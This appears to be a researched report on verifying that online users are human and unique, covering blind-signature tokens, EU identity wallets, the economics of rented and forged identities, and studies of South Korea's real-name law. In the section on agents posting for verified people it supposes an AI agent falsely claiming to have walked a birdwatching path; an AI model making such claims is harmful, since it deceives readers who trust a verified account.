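This privacy makes it hard to replace a credential when someone loses a phone. If Alice loses hers, the department doesn't know which key to cancel. If it gives her a new credential, she may have two, and so may anyone else who claims to have lost a phone. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or credentials that expire quickly. If credentials lasted three months, Alice would wait at most that long for the old one to expire. An issuer could also store an encrypted record of which key belongs to whom. That would make recovery easier, but a thief or a government could try to obtain the record.

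They want several issuers instead of one for the whole world. A single issuer would give the strongest protection against duplicate accounts, but it could set the terms for everyone, and a person it wrongly refused would have nowhere else to go. A few issuers would avoid both problems while still limiting each person to a few credentials. A site can also allow each person more than one account. The forum might allow Alice three, perhaps one for each hobby, without learning that they belong to the same person.

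The credential does not hide information that sites get in other ways. Two sites can still recognise the same visitor from her internet address, the details of her browser, or an unusual subject she writes about on both.

### Signing something without seeing it

A blind signature is another way to keep the site from learning who Alice is, even though the issuer knows. The cryptographer David Chaum invented it in the early 1980s for electronic payments. It works like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the document inside without the signer reading it.

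To set up an ordinary digital signature, the issuer multiplies two prime numbers, for example 5 and 11, to get a modulus of 55. It publishes 55 and a public exponent, 3, and keeps a private exponent, 27, secret. To sign a number smaller than 55, the issuer raises it to the 27th power and divides by 55. The remainder is the signature. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 55. The remainder should be the original number, because the two exponents undo each other.

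Alice wants a signature on a token, the number 7, without letting the issuer see the 7. She and the issuer take these steps:

1. Alice picks a random blinding factor, 3. She cubes it to get 27 and multiplies that by her token, which gives 189. Dividing 189 by 55 leaves 24, and she sends 24 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that Alice is entitled to a token. It raises 24 to the 27th power, which leaves a remainder of 29, and returns 29.
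3. The signing has undone the cube on the blinding factor, so 29 is the signature on 7 multiplied by 3. Alice has to divide by 3 to get rid of it. Since only remainders matter, she can add 55 first, and 84 divided by 3 is 28.
4. Alice gives the forum her token, 7, and its signature, 28. The forum cubes 28 to get 21,952. Dividing by 55 leaves 7, so the signature is genuine.

The issuer saw 24 and 29, and the forum saw 7 and 28. Even if they compare records, they cannot connect the two pairs. Another user with token 3 and blinding factor 2 would also have sent 24, because 3 × 8 = 24. That user would have divided 84 by 2 to get the signature 42, and 42³ leaves a remainder of 3. Every token that Alice could have used gives 24 with some blinding factor, so the issuer's records do not show which one she had.

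Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 55 into 5 × 11 and work out the private exponent. They also pad and scramble the token before signing. Without this, a cheat could choose the signature 2, cube it and present 8 as the token. The check would succeed even though the issuer had signed nothing.

A site that receives tokens can tell that an issuer approved each one, but not whether two came from the same person. A nullifier lets the site recognise the same person every time. With tokens, the issuer enforces any limit by counting how many it signs for each person. *ARC* (2025), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, describes a variation in which one credential works a fixed number of times and no two uses can be linked.

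### A credential from an identity wallet

The EU's identity wallets rely on governments to enrol people. Each member state issues its residents a credential holding details such as name and date of birth. Porcelli notes that EU rules require each person's set of details to be unique within the member state, so a person may still be able to hold credentials from two member states.

To let the wallet show some details and hide the rest, the state hashes each detail together with a random number and signs the list of hashes. If the forum needs to know only that Alice is over 18, her wallet sends the signed list, that one detail and its random number. The forum hashes the detail with its number, finds the result on the list and checks the state's signature. It can't work out the other details from their hashes, because it doesn't have the random numbers that went into them. The wallet also uses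 a key stored on the phone to show that the credential isn't a copy.

A site can even ask for a credential that reveals no details about the user. According to a European Commission discussion paper that Porcelli cites, this is enough to indicate that the user is human, as long as something limits how often each person can use the credential.

The signed list is the same each time Alice sends it, so two sites that receive it can tell that they have the same visitor, and the state that signed it can identify her if a site shares it. The state can issue many copies with different random numbers for the wallet to use once each. The sites then cannot match her visits, but a site that works with the state can still identify her. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent both by showing that she holds a signed credential without sending it.

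Sites that request a credential from a user's wallet must also register with the authorities. This may be reasonable for a bank, but it is burdensome for a hobby forum.

### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes avoiding both problems by putting one registered issuer between the wallet and all the sites. The issuer would check Alice's state credential and give her blind-signed tokens, which the sites would accept without contacting her wallet.

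Suppose she gets 30 tokens a month, which her browser requests from the issuer in one batch. Her wallet shows the credential with none of her details, together with a pseudonym that it uses only with this issuer. The issuer checks the credential, records the 30 tokens under the pseudonym, and signs them blind. When she opens the forum, her browser sends one token. The forum checks the signature against the issuer's published key, checks that nobody has used the token there before, and lets her read until the session ends. At the end of the month, the issuer changes its key and any unused tokens stop working.

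The proposal has five aims:

1. A person with a state credential vouches for every visitor, and for every site that takes part.
2. Nobody learns from the system who reads or publishes what.
3. Nobody can link two visits by the same person, whether to one site or to several.
4. Within one period, a person can appear on a site as only a limited number of visitors, ideally one.
5. People may let programs act for them, within their own limits.

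If sessions last two hours and the forum allows 60 pages an hour, Alice and her AI agents can read at most 30 × 2 × 60 = 3,600 pages a month there. Copying a million pages in a month would require tokens from 278 people. If the forum accepted tokens from two issuers and Alice enrolled with both, her limit would double.

Publishers get a badge instead of a token. The issuer blind-signs the site's address, so readers know a person vouched for the site. The badge does not show that a person wrote the pages.

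A dishonest issuer could try to mark Alice by signing her tokens with a special key that the forum would recognise. Porcelli prevents this by having her browser accept only the key that the issuer has published for everybody. An issuer could also sign tokens for machines without checking any credential, and sites would admit those machines until somebody removed the issuer from the list of trusted issuers. Porcelli leaves open who should keep that list. Timing also leaks some information. If Alice fetches tokens at 8:59 and somebody opens the forum at 9:00, the issuer and the forum can guess that it was her, so her browser should fetch a supply of tokens well in advance.

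A state that ran the issuer would know which people had tokens and how often they refilled, though not where they spent them.

### What cannot yet be deployed

The web side of the proposal could run now because it uses Privacy Pass, a standard for blind tokens that Cloudflare and Apple already use to confirm that a visitor has solved a puzzle or has a genuine device. The issuer has to wait for the wallets and for the EU's registration rules, which apply from 24 December 2026.

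Even then, users could get around the limit on each person, because the wallet's current design lets them delete a pseudonym and create another. Alice could get her 30 tokens, delete the pseudonym under which the issuer counted them, and return for 30 more. The wallet's designers still list a limit on pseudonyms as a requirement, but no wallet supports one yet.

Porcelli's ideal version has no issuer. Alice's wallet would give each site a zero-knowledge proof that she has a credential, along with a different pseudonym for each site and period, and she would appear on each site exactly once. Some of this exists. A published method produces such a proof on a phone in under a second, but it must reveal at least one of her details. The EU's reference wallet app does not have such proofs switched on, and the Commission's specifications for them leave out pseudonyms. The ideal version would also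 send all traffic through Tor, a network that hides internet addresses. Tor works, but few people use it for everyday browsing.

For social platforms, the lack of a pseudonym matters more than the lack of a zero-knowledge proof. Thirty tokens are about right for a daily reader of the forum, but they also let Alice appear as 30 visitors and cast 30 votes. If the forum bans her, she can return unrecognised with her next token. Porcelli accepts that a site must be able to recognise and refuse visitors who comment, edit or vote. The version that sites could deploy first would therefore help a publisher keep out undeclared crawlers, but would do little for a forum troubled by sockpuppets.

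### Machines that sign their own requests

A search engine's crawler has no reason to pretend to be a person, and many sites want it to visit. Web Bot Auth, a standard in development, would let any site check the kind of signature that Cloudflare already accepts from crawlers. The crawler's operator publishes a public key, which the site looks up to confirm whose crawler is visiting before deciding whether to let it in. Under Porcelli's proposal, sites would admit these crawlers separately from visitors with tokens.

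The signature identifies the operator, such as Google, but not the person, if any, for whom the machine is working. When an AI agent spends one of Alice's tokens, the token shows that a person vouches for the agent without identifying either of them. A bot whose owner wants to hide would provide neither a signature nor a token. Signatures therefore help a site recognise the machines it wants to admit, but the site still has to check everyone else.

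### The methods compared

The table describes each check at the moment when the user passes it. None of them shows who uses the account afterwards.

| Method | Is a person present? | Only one account each? | Is the person named? | Who holds the data | What the site learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Somebody unlocked the device, unless software imitated it | No | No | The user's device, and sometimes a cloud account | A public key that no other site has |
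| Selfie video | Yes, if the video is genuine | Only if the site compares each face with all earlier ones | No | The site or a company it hires | The face, or only that the user passed |
| Document and matching face | Yes, if the video is genuine | Only if somebody keeps a record of people already checked | Yes | The site or a company it hires | Name, date of birth and other details, or only that the user passed |
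| World ID | Yes at the iris scan; later, only that somebody has the phone | Yes, if the Orb and the matching work | No | Images on the user's phone; iris codes split among outside organisations | That the user enrolled, and a nullifier |
| Wallet credential shown to the site | Somebody unlocked the wallet | Not reliably, because users can replace their pseudonyms | Only if the site asks for the name | The state and the user's phone | The details it asks for, and a signed list that other sites could match |
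| Wallet credential exchanged for blind tokens | Somebody unlocked the wallet at the last refill | No; a limited number of visits per pseudonym | No | The state, the user's phone and the issuer, which records refills | That a trusted issuer signed the token |

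## Does verification keep bots out?

Verification makes accounts more expensive and can limit how many each person opens. This keeps out operators whose accounts earn less than they now cost. Operators who can get verified accounts cheaply, or who value them highly, can still get in. They can rent or buy an account from a real person, forge a face or document, or steal someone's identity. The owner of a verified account can also let an AI agent post for them, which involves no fraud.

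### What a verified account has to earn

As an illustration, suppose a spam account earns its operator $2 before the platform removes it, and phone verification costs ten cents, about what vendors charge for X or Instagram. The operator makes $1.90 per account, or $19,000 on 10,000 accounts. If the platform instead requires proof of identity and the operator has to rent a real person's identity for $10, each account loses $8, so the spammer gives up even though the platform has not detected any bots.

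A political campaign may value an account more. If a trusted voice in a local debate is worth $50 to the campaign, it gains $40 on each identity it rents for $10, so it keeps renting them. But $1,000 buys only 100 rented identities, compared with 10,000 phone-verified accounts.

These sums assume that each identity is used to open one account. If a site allows k accounts per person, the operator spreads the $10 over k accounts, and the spammer makes a profit once k times $2 is more than $10.

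| Accounts allowed per person (k) | Cost per account | Spammer's profit or loss per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | −$8.00 |
| 3 | $3.33 | −$1.33 |
| 5 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 10 | $1.00 | +$1.00 |
| 300 | $0.03 | +$1.97 |

An identity check with no limit on accounts per person can be cheaper to defeat than a phone check. The limit also has to count accounts the platform has removed. If a person may replace a banned account every week, one rented identity supplies 52 accounts in a year, at 19 cents each.

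The operator can also use the same rented identity on other sites. If six sites each yield $2, the operator takes in $12, which covers the $10 rent even if every site allows only one account. Giving each user a different code name on every site protects privacy but prevents the sites from warning one another about a rented identity.

Porcelli works out that a dishonest user could sell at most their own allowance of visits to each site under the Clear Human Web, provided that wallets can limit everyone to one pseudonym. With an allowance of one, a seller has to stay off a site while the buyer uses it. But the site can't identify the seller, so it can't punish them.

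### Idena's paid humans

The best evidence on rented identities comes from Idena, the network whose members all took a test at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, but the paper's findings are unflattering to it.

Idena paid its members in cryptocurrency for proving that they were human. Every one to three weeks, they had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each a set of photographs that told a story in one order but not in another. Bots failed to create accounts during the period studied, but a few unusually quick people could keep two or three accounts.

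The network also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each member's rewards, and anyone who withdrew the locked money lost their verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the account's secret key could withdraw that money right after the sale, leaving the buyer with a worthless account. The buyer would also have had to pass the next test.

Operators bypassed this by paying people every round instead of buying their accounts once. The operators held the secret keys, and some gave participants modified software that hid the keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 people to take the tests for pay in local currency. An Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part, though it's unclear whether anyone paid them.

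The median reward was $14 per account per round, and typical earnings in Indonesia, where another large operator worked, were about 72 cents an hour. An operator who paid 500 people $1 each for 15 minutes would have made a profit of $6,500 a round, including $1,400 that the network locked. Even at the lowest reward, $1.60, the profit would have been $300.

By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and 48% of its rewards. Ohlhaver and colleagues inferred this from the network's public transactions. They found groups of accounts that sent money to the same place at the same moment, which is good evidence that one party held all the keys in each group. They examined only groups of more than 100 accounts, so the true share of accounts is probably higher than 40%.

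The transactions don't show what the participants understood or agreed to. Some may have gladly handed the work to somebody more competent. Ohlhaver and colleagues think most did not know what they were giving up. They base this partly on the fact that nobody advertised such a service or complained publicly about a broken deal. Two operators who together ran about 14% of accounts confirmed that they paid people to take the tests.

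Idena limited the damage to its votes by letting accounts join openly declared groups, each with a single vote. In May 2022, groups of more than 15 accounts contained 61% of the accounts but had only 2.4% of the votes. Operators accepted this because declaring a group saved them from running separate software for every account, and they still collected every account's rewards. Someone who rents accounts to swing a vote on a social platform would have no reason to declare the group, because they want the votes.

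Idena's rewards created much of the market that undermined it, but social platforms don't normally pay people to verify themselves. An operator on another platform would have to pay participants out of what the accounts earn from spam or influence. Still, Idena shows that people can be recruited for a few dollars, so the $10 in the example may be too high.

Making people verify themselves again doesn't necessarily stop renting. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), the computer scientist Bryan Ford points out that even if everyone has to take a test at the same time, an attacker can send a different hired person each time. In a later model on his website, bford.info, the attacker's fake identities earn enough to pay the hired people, and the attacker doubles their number in each round. An iris or face comparison would expose a substitute, so the attacker would have to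 keep paying the same person.

### The trade in World ID accounts

People have also sold accounts that they opened with an iris scan. World, formerly Worldcoin, gave people cryptocurrency for enrolling. Many of the people queuing for scans at a Singapore shopping centre in 2024 were migrant workers who seemed to be following agents' instructions. One worker said each of them received about $45 in cash (presumably Singapore dollars, or about US$34) for handing over a new account and its tokens, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024).

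Singapore police arrested five people on suspicion of providing payment services without a licence and seized more than 200 phones (Singapore Police Force, *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement*, 2024). The police also warned that people who sell their accounts will be liable if the buyers use them for crime. Such warnings may raise the price of accounts, because sellers now have more to lose.

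Other reported prices are lower and less reliable. In 2023 a Chinese outlet reported offers of iris scans from Cambodia for under $30, but did not establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked for registration, according to Biometric Update's *worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. The company said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. In April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that there was a black market in verified accounts, Basu (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*. A screenshot he shared showed accounts for as little as 50 cents, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT сompares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*.

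The spammer in the example would lose $32 on each account at a price of $34 and make $1.50 at 50 cents. Neither price is a good estimate of what a World ID costs a bot operator, because the Singapore buyers also got the tokens, which may have been all they wanted, and a screenshot of an offer doesn't show that the accounts worked.

World has proposed having a user's phone compare their face with that of the person who enrolled, which would make a sold account much less useful. But Ohlhaver and colleagues quote the company as admitting that it can't be certain a phone is running the right software.

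### Forged and stolen identities

Forgers may use a generated face, an altered document, or someone's real document with a matching fake video. NASCUS, an American association of credit union supervisors, reports in *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap ‘Full Identity Packs’ Undermine Biometric Security* (2026) that criminals can buy a scan of an identity document, a matching selfie and personal data for about the price of a takeaway meal. It adds that criminals also fool live video checks with software that imitates a camera. They can reuse each identity to open more accounts, which lowers the cost per account unless the companies involved compare records.

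The cost of getting a fake account through a check depends on how often attempts succeed. If each attempt costs 50 cents and one in 20 succeeds, a working account costs $10, and the spammer in the example loses money. If half succeed, it costs $1 and the spammer profits. The platform can raise the cost by blocking a device after a few failures.

Few figures on these success rates are public, even though the rates largely determine whether a check is worth having. The companies that run the checks have little reason to publicize their failures. A published rate would also go out of date quickly, because a check that stopped last year's fake faces may not stop this year's.

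Fraudsters can get around verification by taking over accounts that have already passed it. In late July 2026, they got into the accounts of nearly 500 users of Polymarket's American betting service. Torpey (2026) explains in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* that anyone who tried to open a new account with an existing user's details, such as a stolen Social Security number, was let into that user's live account.

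Personal information is not secret enough for verification to keep bots out. A few weeks before Torpey's report, criminals offered 153 million driving licences for sale after a breach at an identity verification company. Criminals can therefore steal documents collected for one check and use them to defeat others.

Thieves can also sell whole accounts. Researchers monitored 11 online marketplaces from February to June 2024 and found 38,253 social media accounts for sale, at a median price of $157. That is too expensive for $2 spam, but the accounts might suit a fraudster who needs one with a history and real followers.

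### Verified people who spam

Some spammers can pass any identity check because they use their own identities. X requires official ID from users who want a share of its advertising revenue. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X has still had to remove accounts from the revenue programme for begging for likes and replies. The ID check presumably let X identify the people it was paying, but it didn't improve their posts.

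Removing the payments reduces what an account earns, which can be as effective as raising its cost. If the $2 account earned only five cents, even a ten-cent phone verification would make it unprofitable.

A spammer may also find a paid badge worth its fee if it makes readers more trusting. This happens on Facebook and Instagram, where Maldita.es found 170 fraudulent profiles with blue ticks. Users often complain about spam accounts with badges on X too, but there seems to be no comparable count for that platform.

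### When a program posts for a verified person

Alice, the birdwatcher, could pass the forum's strictest check and then tell an AI agent to answer every question about warblers. Her account would then be a social bot because software writes all its posts, though it would still belong to a verified person. Porcelli's proposal deliberately allows this, and no site could tell Alice from her agent.

One view is that this is acceptable as long as Alice answers for what the agent does. If it posts spam, the forum bans her, and she can't return if each person is limited to one account. An agent may also help someone who can't type easily or who writes in a second language. Adler and colleagues similarly intend personhood credentials to stop one person from posing as many, not to rid a site of AI-run accounts, which are often harmless. They reason that a lie spreads less easily without a crowd of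 apparently independent accounts to repeat it.

Companies are beginning to build products on this view. In October 2026 World launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks and cryptographic credentials with verification of AI agents, according to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. This makes sense for a bank, which mainly needs to know that a customer authorised a payment, not who filled in the form.

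Conversation is different, because many readers want a person to have written what they read. The News International reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, justified removing accounts that reply automatically by saying that the site's core value is "providing an authentic pulse on humanity". A birdwatcher who asks whether the path to a hide is muddy wants to hear from somebody who has walked it. If Alice's agent answers, it may falsely claim to have walked the path, and readers may believe it because her account is verified.

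No identity check shows who wrote a text. A forum could ask for a member's fingerprint before every post, but that would prove only that the member approved the post, perhaps without reading it. A rule that people must write their own posts relies on members' honesty and on text detectors, which make mistakes.

The right view for a site depends on what it needs from its members. If Alice's agent casts her vote in a poll, the forum still counts her only once, although the votes would be less independent if hundreds of members let the same company's assistant choose for them. If the agent writes 500 replies a day, limiting Alice to one account would not stop it. The forum would also need to limit posts, and labeling automated replies would let readers decide how much to trust them.

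### What happened when Tinder checked newcomers

Few platforms have published figures from before and after they introduced a check. Match Group, which owns the dating app Tinder, is an exception. Its Face Check asks new members to record a video selfie, then compares the face with their profile photographs and looks for it on other accounts. Match Group announced in *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025) that Face Check was compulsory for new users in seven countries and California.

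According to the announcement, users' exposure to "potential bad actors" fell by more than 60%, and reports of bad actors fell by more than 40%. In February 2026, Match Group reported in *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) that interactions with bad actors fell by more than 50% where the check applied.

These falls are large, but Face Check may not have caused all of them, since Match Group attributes the 2025 results to Face Check together with other recent safety measures. The company's "bad actors" include human scammers and spammers as well as bots, so the figures don't show how many bots Face Check kept out. Match Group also has an interest in good results.

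Match Group's measure of exposure may exaggerate the fall. On an earnings call, the company said the 60% refers to views of profiles that it later identified as bad actors. Fakes that pass a face check are probably more convincing, so the company may identify a smaller share of them. Suppose users viewed 1,000 fake profiles before the check and the company later recognised 80% of them, or 800. If they viewed 500 afterwards and it recognised only 64%, or 320, the reported fall would be 60%, but the true fall would be 50%. User reports don't depend on the company's detection in the same way, so the 40% fall in reports supports the claim that the check helped.

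Match Group also said that the check reduced monthly users in its test markets by a low single-digit percentage, and that the effect shrank over time. The decline includes any bots the check kept out and any people who refused to send a video. Unless new members replaced them, both groups must have been small, which suggests that a small number of fake accounts had been getting a lot of views.

Face checks suit Tinder unusually well because nearly every profile needs a photograph, and scammers often use somebody else's. On X, there may be no face to compare, because an account can show a cartoon or a landscape. Some of Tinder's scammers may also have moved to other dating apps, which would look like a success in Match Group's figures for Tinder.

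X's own check, which it introduced in October 2026, is too new to judge. To find out whether it works, X could introduce it in some countries before others and have reviewers examine random samples of accounts in both groups. It would also have to count the people who left because of the check, since losing enough members could leave a platform worse off even if it halved its bots.

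## Do people behave better when they must use their real identity?

Many people who want platforms to verify their users worry more about abuse than about bots. They expect people to be less cruel if they have to answer for what they write. South Korea tried mandatory verification nationally from 2007 to 2012, and several websites have changed their identity rules, letting researchers compare comments before and after.

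### The case for accountability

An anonymous attacker can harm someone without risking anything. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote about men abusing women on an anonymous forum. The women suffered in their real lives, while anonymity protected the men from consequences in theirs. If the forum had known the men's names, the women could have sued them.

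Traceability could also prevent abuse. Suppose a man thinks an insult carries a one in 100,000 chance of a $20,000 fine, roughly the maximum for online libel in South Korea in 2012. His expected cost is 20 cents. If registration raises the chance to one in 1,000, his expected cost is $20, which is probably more than the insult is worth to him. The rule could deter him without making him kinder, and it would work even if it restrained only the few people who write most of the abuse.

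Some comparisons of newspapers suggest that people are more civil when they can't comment anonymously. In 2014 Arthur Santana found that 53% of anonymous comments on American newspapers' sites were uncivil, compared with 29% of comments on sites that did not allow anonymity. But the papers had different readers and perhaps different moderators, so the gap may not be due to names alone.

"Real identity" also combines several properties. Moore and colleagues distinguish traceability, which lets somebody link an account to a person, from durability, which makes an account hard to discard and replace. They also describe connectedness, which lets readers link someone's posts in one place to the rest of that person's life. If the birdwatching forum keeps Alice Moreau's name on file while she posts as marshwren, she is traceable. If she can't easily replace marshwren, her account is also durable.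 Her employer and her cousins can easily find her posts only if the forum displays "Alice Moreau".

### South Korea's real-name rule

In 2005 a woman on a South Korean subway train refused to clean up after her dog. A witness posted her photograph online, and within days strangers had identified her and were asking about her parents. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) gives this as an example of the harassment that led to the real-name law. Politicians had other reasons too. According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, an earlier rule for election websites was introduced because incumbents worried that unregulated comments would hurt their results.

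The wider law took effect in July 2007. It covered portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Blogs and social networks were exempt because the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, considered them private.

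Before posting, a user typically entered a name and a resident registration number, which the state assigns to each citizen, and a credit rating agency confirmed that they matched. The site had to keep the record until six months after the post came down. It didn't have to display the name, and most sites let people write under nicknames. Under the law, the site and the police could therefore identify a post's author, but other readers usually couldn't.

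YouTube refused to comply in 2009 and turned off uploads and comments for users in South Korea. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) reports that users got around this by changing the country in their settings.

### Did Koreans become more polite?

Cho and Kim collected posts from a large portal's discussion forum, where people argued about politics under nicknames, and from a newspaper's forum, which already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law began, and did the same for the summer of 2006 as a comparison.

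| Forum | Year | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Posts with swear words, next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal, nicknames | 2007, law begins between the periods | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal, nicknames | 2006, no law | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper, real names | 2007, law begins between the periods | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper, real names | 2006, no law | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the portal, swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points in the same season of 2006. If 2007 would otherwise have followed the same course as 2006, the law cut swearing by about 2.2 points, a large drop from a rate of around 5%. But the same calculation implies that the law raised swearing by about 1.8 points on the newspaper forum, where people already posted under their real names and the law changed almost nothing. Swearing seems to vary from one summer to the next by nearly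 as much as the law's supposed effect on the portal.

Over six months the portal's rate fell further, from 5.58% to 3.26%. That period included the December 2007 presidential election, and the number of posts rose sharply, so the people posting and the subjects they discussed had changed.

Cho and Kim also followed individual users. Of 199 portal users who swore in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after. In 2006, when there was no such change, the figure was 30% of 378 users. There is little sign that the law restrained the people it was aimed at. One reason may be that most large Korean sites already asked for registration numbers at sign-up, so the law may mainly have reminded users that somebody could trace them.

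*An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) compared posts on a community portal over a much shorter period, ten days before and after the law according to Cho and Kim. Slander and swearing fell in replies, especially replies to abusive posts, but not in the posts that started discussions. People may have become more careful about joining a quarrel. They also wrote fewer posts and deleted more of them, which suggests that the law discouraged some ordinary speech too.

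The regulator's own figures show little change. Malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to Global Voices.

By April 2012 the government had announced that it would repeal the law, and some news sites had stopped checking identities. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compared 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during a two-week election campaign. On sites that still verified identities, 18.1% of comments contained insults or swear words, compared with 11.5% on sites that had stopped. The law probably didn't cause the extra abuse. Only five of the 26 sites still complied, and their readers may have been angrier to begin with.

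The sites also let people comment through an account on a social network such as Facebook or Twitter, which showed the commenter's profile to readers. Of these comments, 10.7% were abusive, compared with 17.0% of other comments. People who meant to be abusive may have avoided linking their profiles, so the gap probably overstates how much a visible profile restrains people. Still, it suggests commenters cared more about what their friends might see than about a record in a company's files.

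Some judged the law a failure, but *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) calls it a partial success that kept public support. That support doesn't show that comments improved, since people may value the law for giving victims someone to sue, even if it deters few attackers.

### The theft of 35 million people's data

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Korea Times reported that Nate had 33 million users and Cyworld 25 million, or 35 million people after the company allowed for overlap. South Korea had about 50 million inhabitants. The hackers took names, email addresses, phone numbers, and encoded passwords and resident registration numbers.

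Unlike a stolen password, a stolen registration number was something Koreans could hardly ever change. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. That is plausible, but the law was not the only cause, since large sites had collected the numbers before 2007 and the law didn't cover social networks.

The theft also undermined the rule, because sites could check only that a name matched a number. Anyone with a stolen name and number could post abuse as somebody else, and the police would then trace the post to an innocent person. As more records leaked, a match became weaker evidence of who had written a post.

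In August 2011 the South Korean government said it would abandon its real-name system, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011). The courts struck down the law before the government finished repealing it.

### Why the Constitutional Court struck the rule down

The news site Media Today and three people who had been unable to comment anonymously challenged the law. On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea ruled unanimously for them. The court accepted that preventing defamation was a legitimate aim and that identifying users was a suitable way to pursue it, but found that the law restricted freedom too much for what it achieved.

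The judges thought that the state had less intrusive ways to deal with abuse. Investigators could often trace a poster through an internet address, sites could remove or block illegal posts, and victims could sue. An abuser could mislead investigators by borrowing somebody else's computer, but could also do so by borrowing somebody else's registration number.

They also found the rule too broad. It made innocent people identify themselves all year round, whatever they wanted to write. A site had to keep a poster's details for as long as the post stayed up, possibly forever. The regulator relied on outside estimates of visitor numbers to decide which sites the rule covered, and nobody could say exactly how to count visitors from abroad or people who came back several times a day. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without registration numbers often couldn't post at all.

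The Court noted that the regulator's own research did not show a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Users could move to foreign sites, and a growing number were using social networks that the rule did not cover. The judges concluded that people unsure of what was illegal would often stay silent rather than give their names.

In 2021 the Court also struck down the separate rule for news sites during election campaigns. In December 2022, however, it voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*). People who refuse to identify themselves on those boards can still criticise officials elsewhere.

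### Three comment systems at the Huffington Post

The Korean law made people traceable but let them keep their nicknames. The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed the other two parts of identity, one after the other. Until December 2013, readers could comment under any name and easily switch to another, and some used many accounts to harass people. The site then required new users to confirm their accounts through Facebook, though they could still use a pseudonym. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook's own system, which showed each person's Facebook name and picture.

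Moore and colleagues collected more than 45 million comments from January 2013 to early 2015. They scored each for "cognitive complexity", which rises with long words and with words such as "because" and "perhaps", and falls with words such as "absolutely". The score roughly indicates whether a writer gives reasons and considers more than one side. It doesn't measure politeness, so an elaborate insult could score well.

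After the first change, the score rose by 0.24 points among the 47,657 people who commented both before and after it. For comparison, an earlier study found a gap of 0.32 points between government and opposition speakers in the Swiss parliament. After the second change, the score fell among the 8,805 people whom Moore and colleagues could track into the Facebook system. The best-argued comments therefore came when people had lasting pseudonyms.

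Moore and colleagues suggest that the fall happened because people were writing for a different audience. People using pseudonyms wrote for other readers of the article, but once they used their Facebook names, they may have written partly for friends, who often agreed with them and didn't need convincing. This is speculation, and the study had no similar site without the changes for comparison. The Huffington Post may also have changed its moderation. The 8,805 people had already used their Facebook profiles on the site before June 2014, so they probably minded being recognised less than other commenters did.

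The rise after the first change also has more than one possible explanation. The number of commenters fell sharply, partly because blocked users found it harder to return. Those who remained may have argued more patiently because the trolls had gone, rather than because they were worried about their own reputations.

According to other notes on the project, from a conference and posted on snurb.info, the volume of offensive language fell overall across the changes. This may be partly because there were fewer comments.

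### Named and angry on a petition site

Displaying a real name can also be associated with more aggression. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) studied all 532,197 comments from 1,612 petitions on the German site openPetition between 2010 and 2013. Everyone who signed gave the site a real name and address, then chose whether to show the name publicly. About 29% of commenters hid theirs.

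The study searched comments for 1,481 insults, swear words and expressions of disgust, and about a fifth of comments contained at least one. After allowing for the length of the comment, the petition and other differences, people who hid their names used about three fewer aggressive expressions per 100 comments than those who showed them. The average was 37 per 100 comments.

Rost and colleagues attribute this to the commenters' motives. Someone who calls a minister corrupt on a petition usually feels morally right and wants others to join in. Using a real name makes the accusation more credible and earns the writer some respect among supporters. The gap was wider on petitions about controversial subjects or scandals, which fits this explanation.

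The study doesn't show that displaying a name makes people more aggressive. People chose whether to display their names, and those most committed to a cause may have been both angrier and prouder to sign. Petition sites also attract people who agree with one another, and most of the targets were institutions. Insulting a federal ministry may win applause, whereas insulting a neighbour on a village forum can lead to a confrontation in person. The study's word list also includes "inhuman", so it captures harsh criticism that few people would call abuse.

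Everyone had given the site their names, so the study can't show what happens when nobody can trace a commenter. But it does weaken the idea that people attack others only when they can hide. In the University of Zurich's *Trolls often waive their anonymity online*, Stahel warns that removing anonymity might even increase storms of outrage.

### Facebook and Google+

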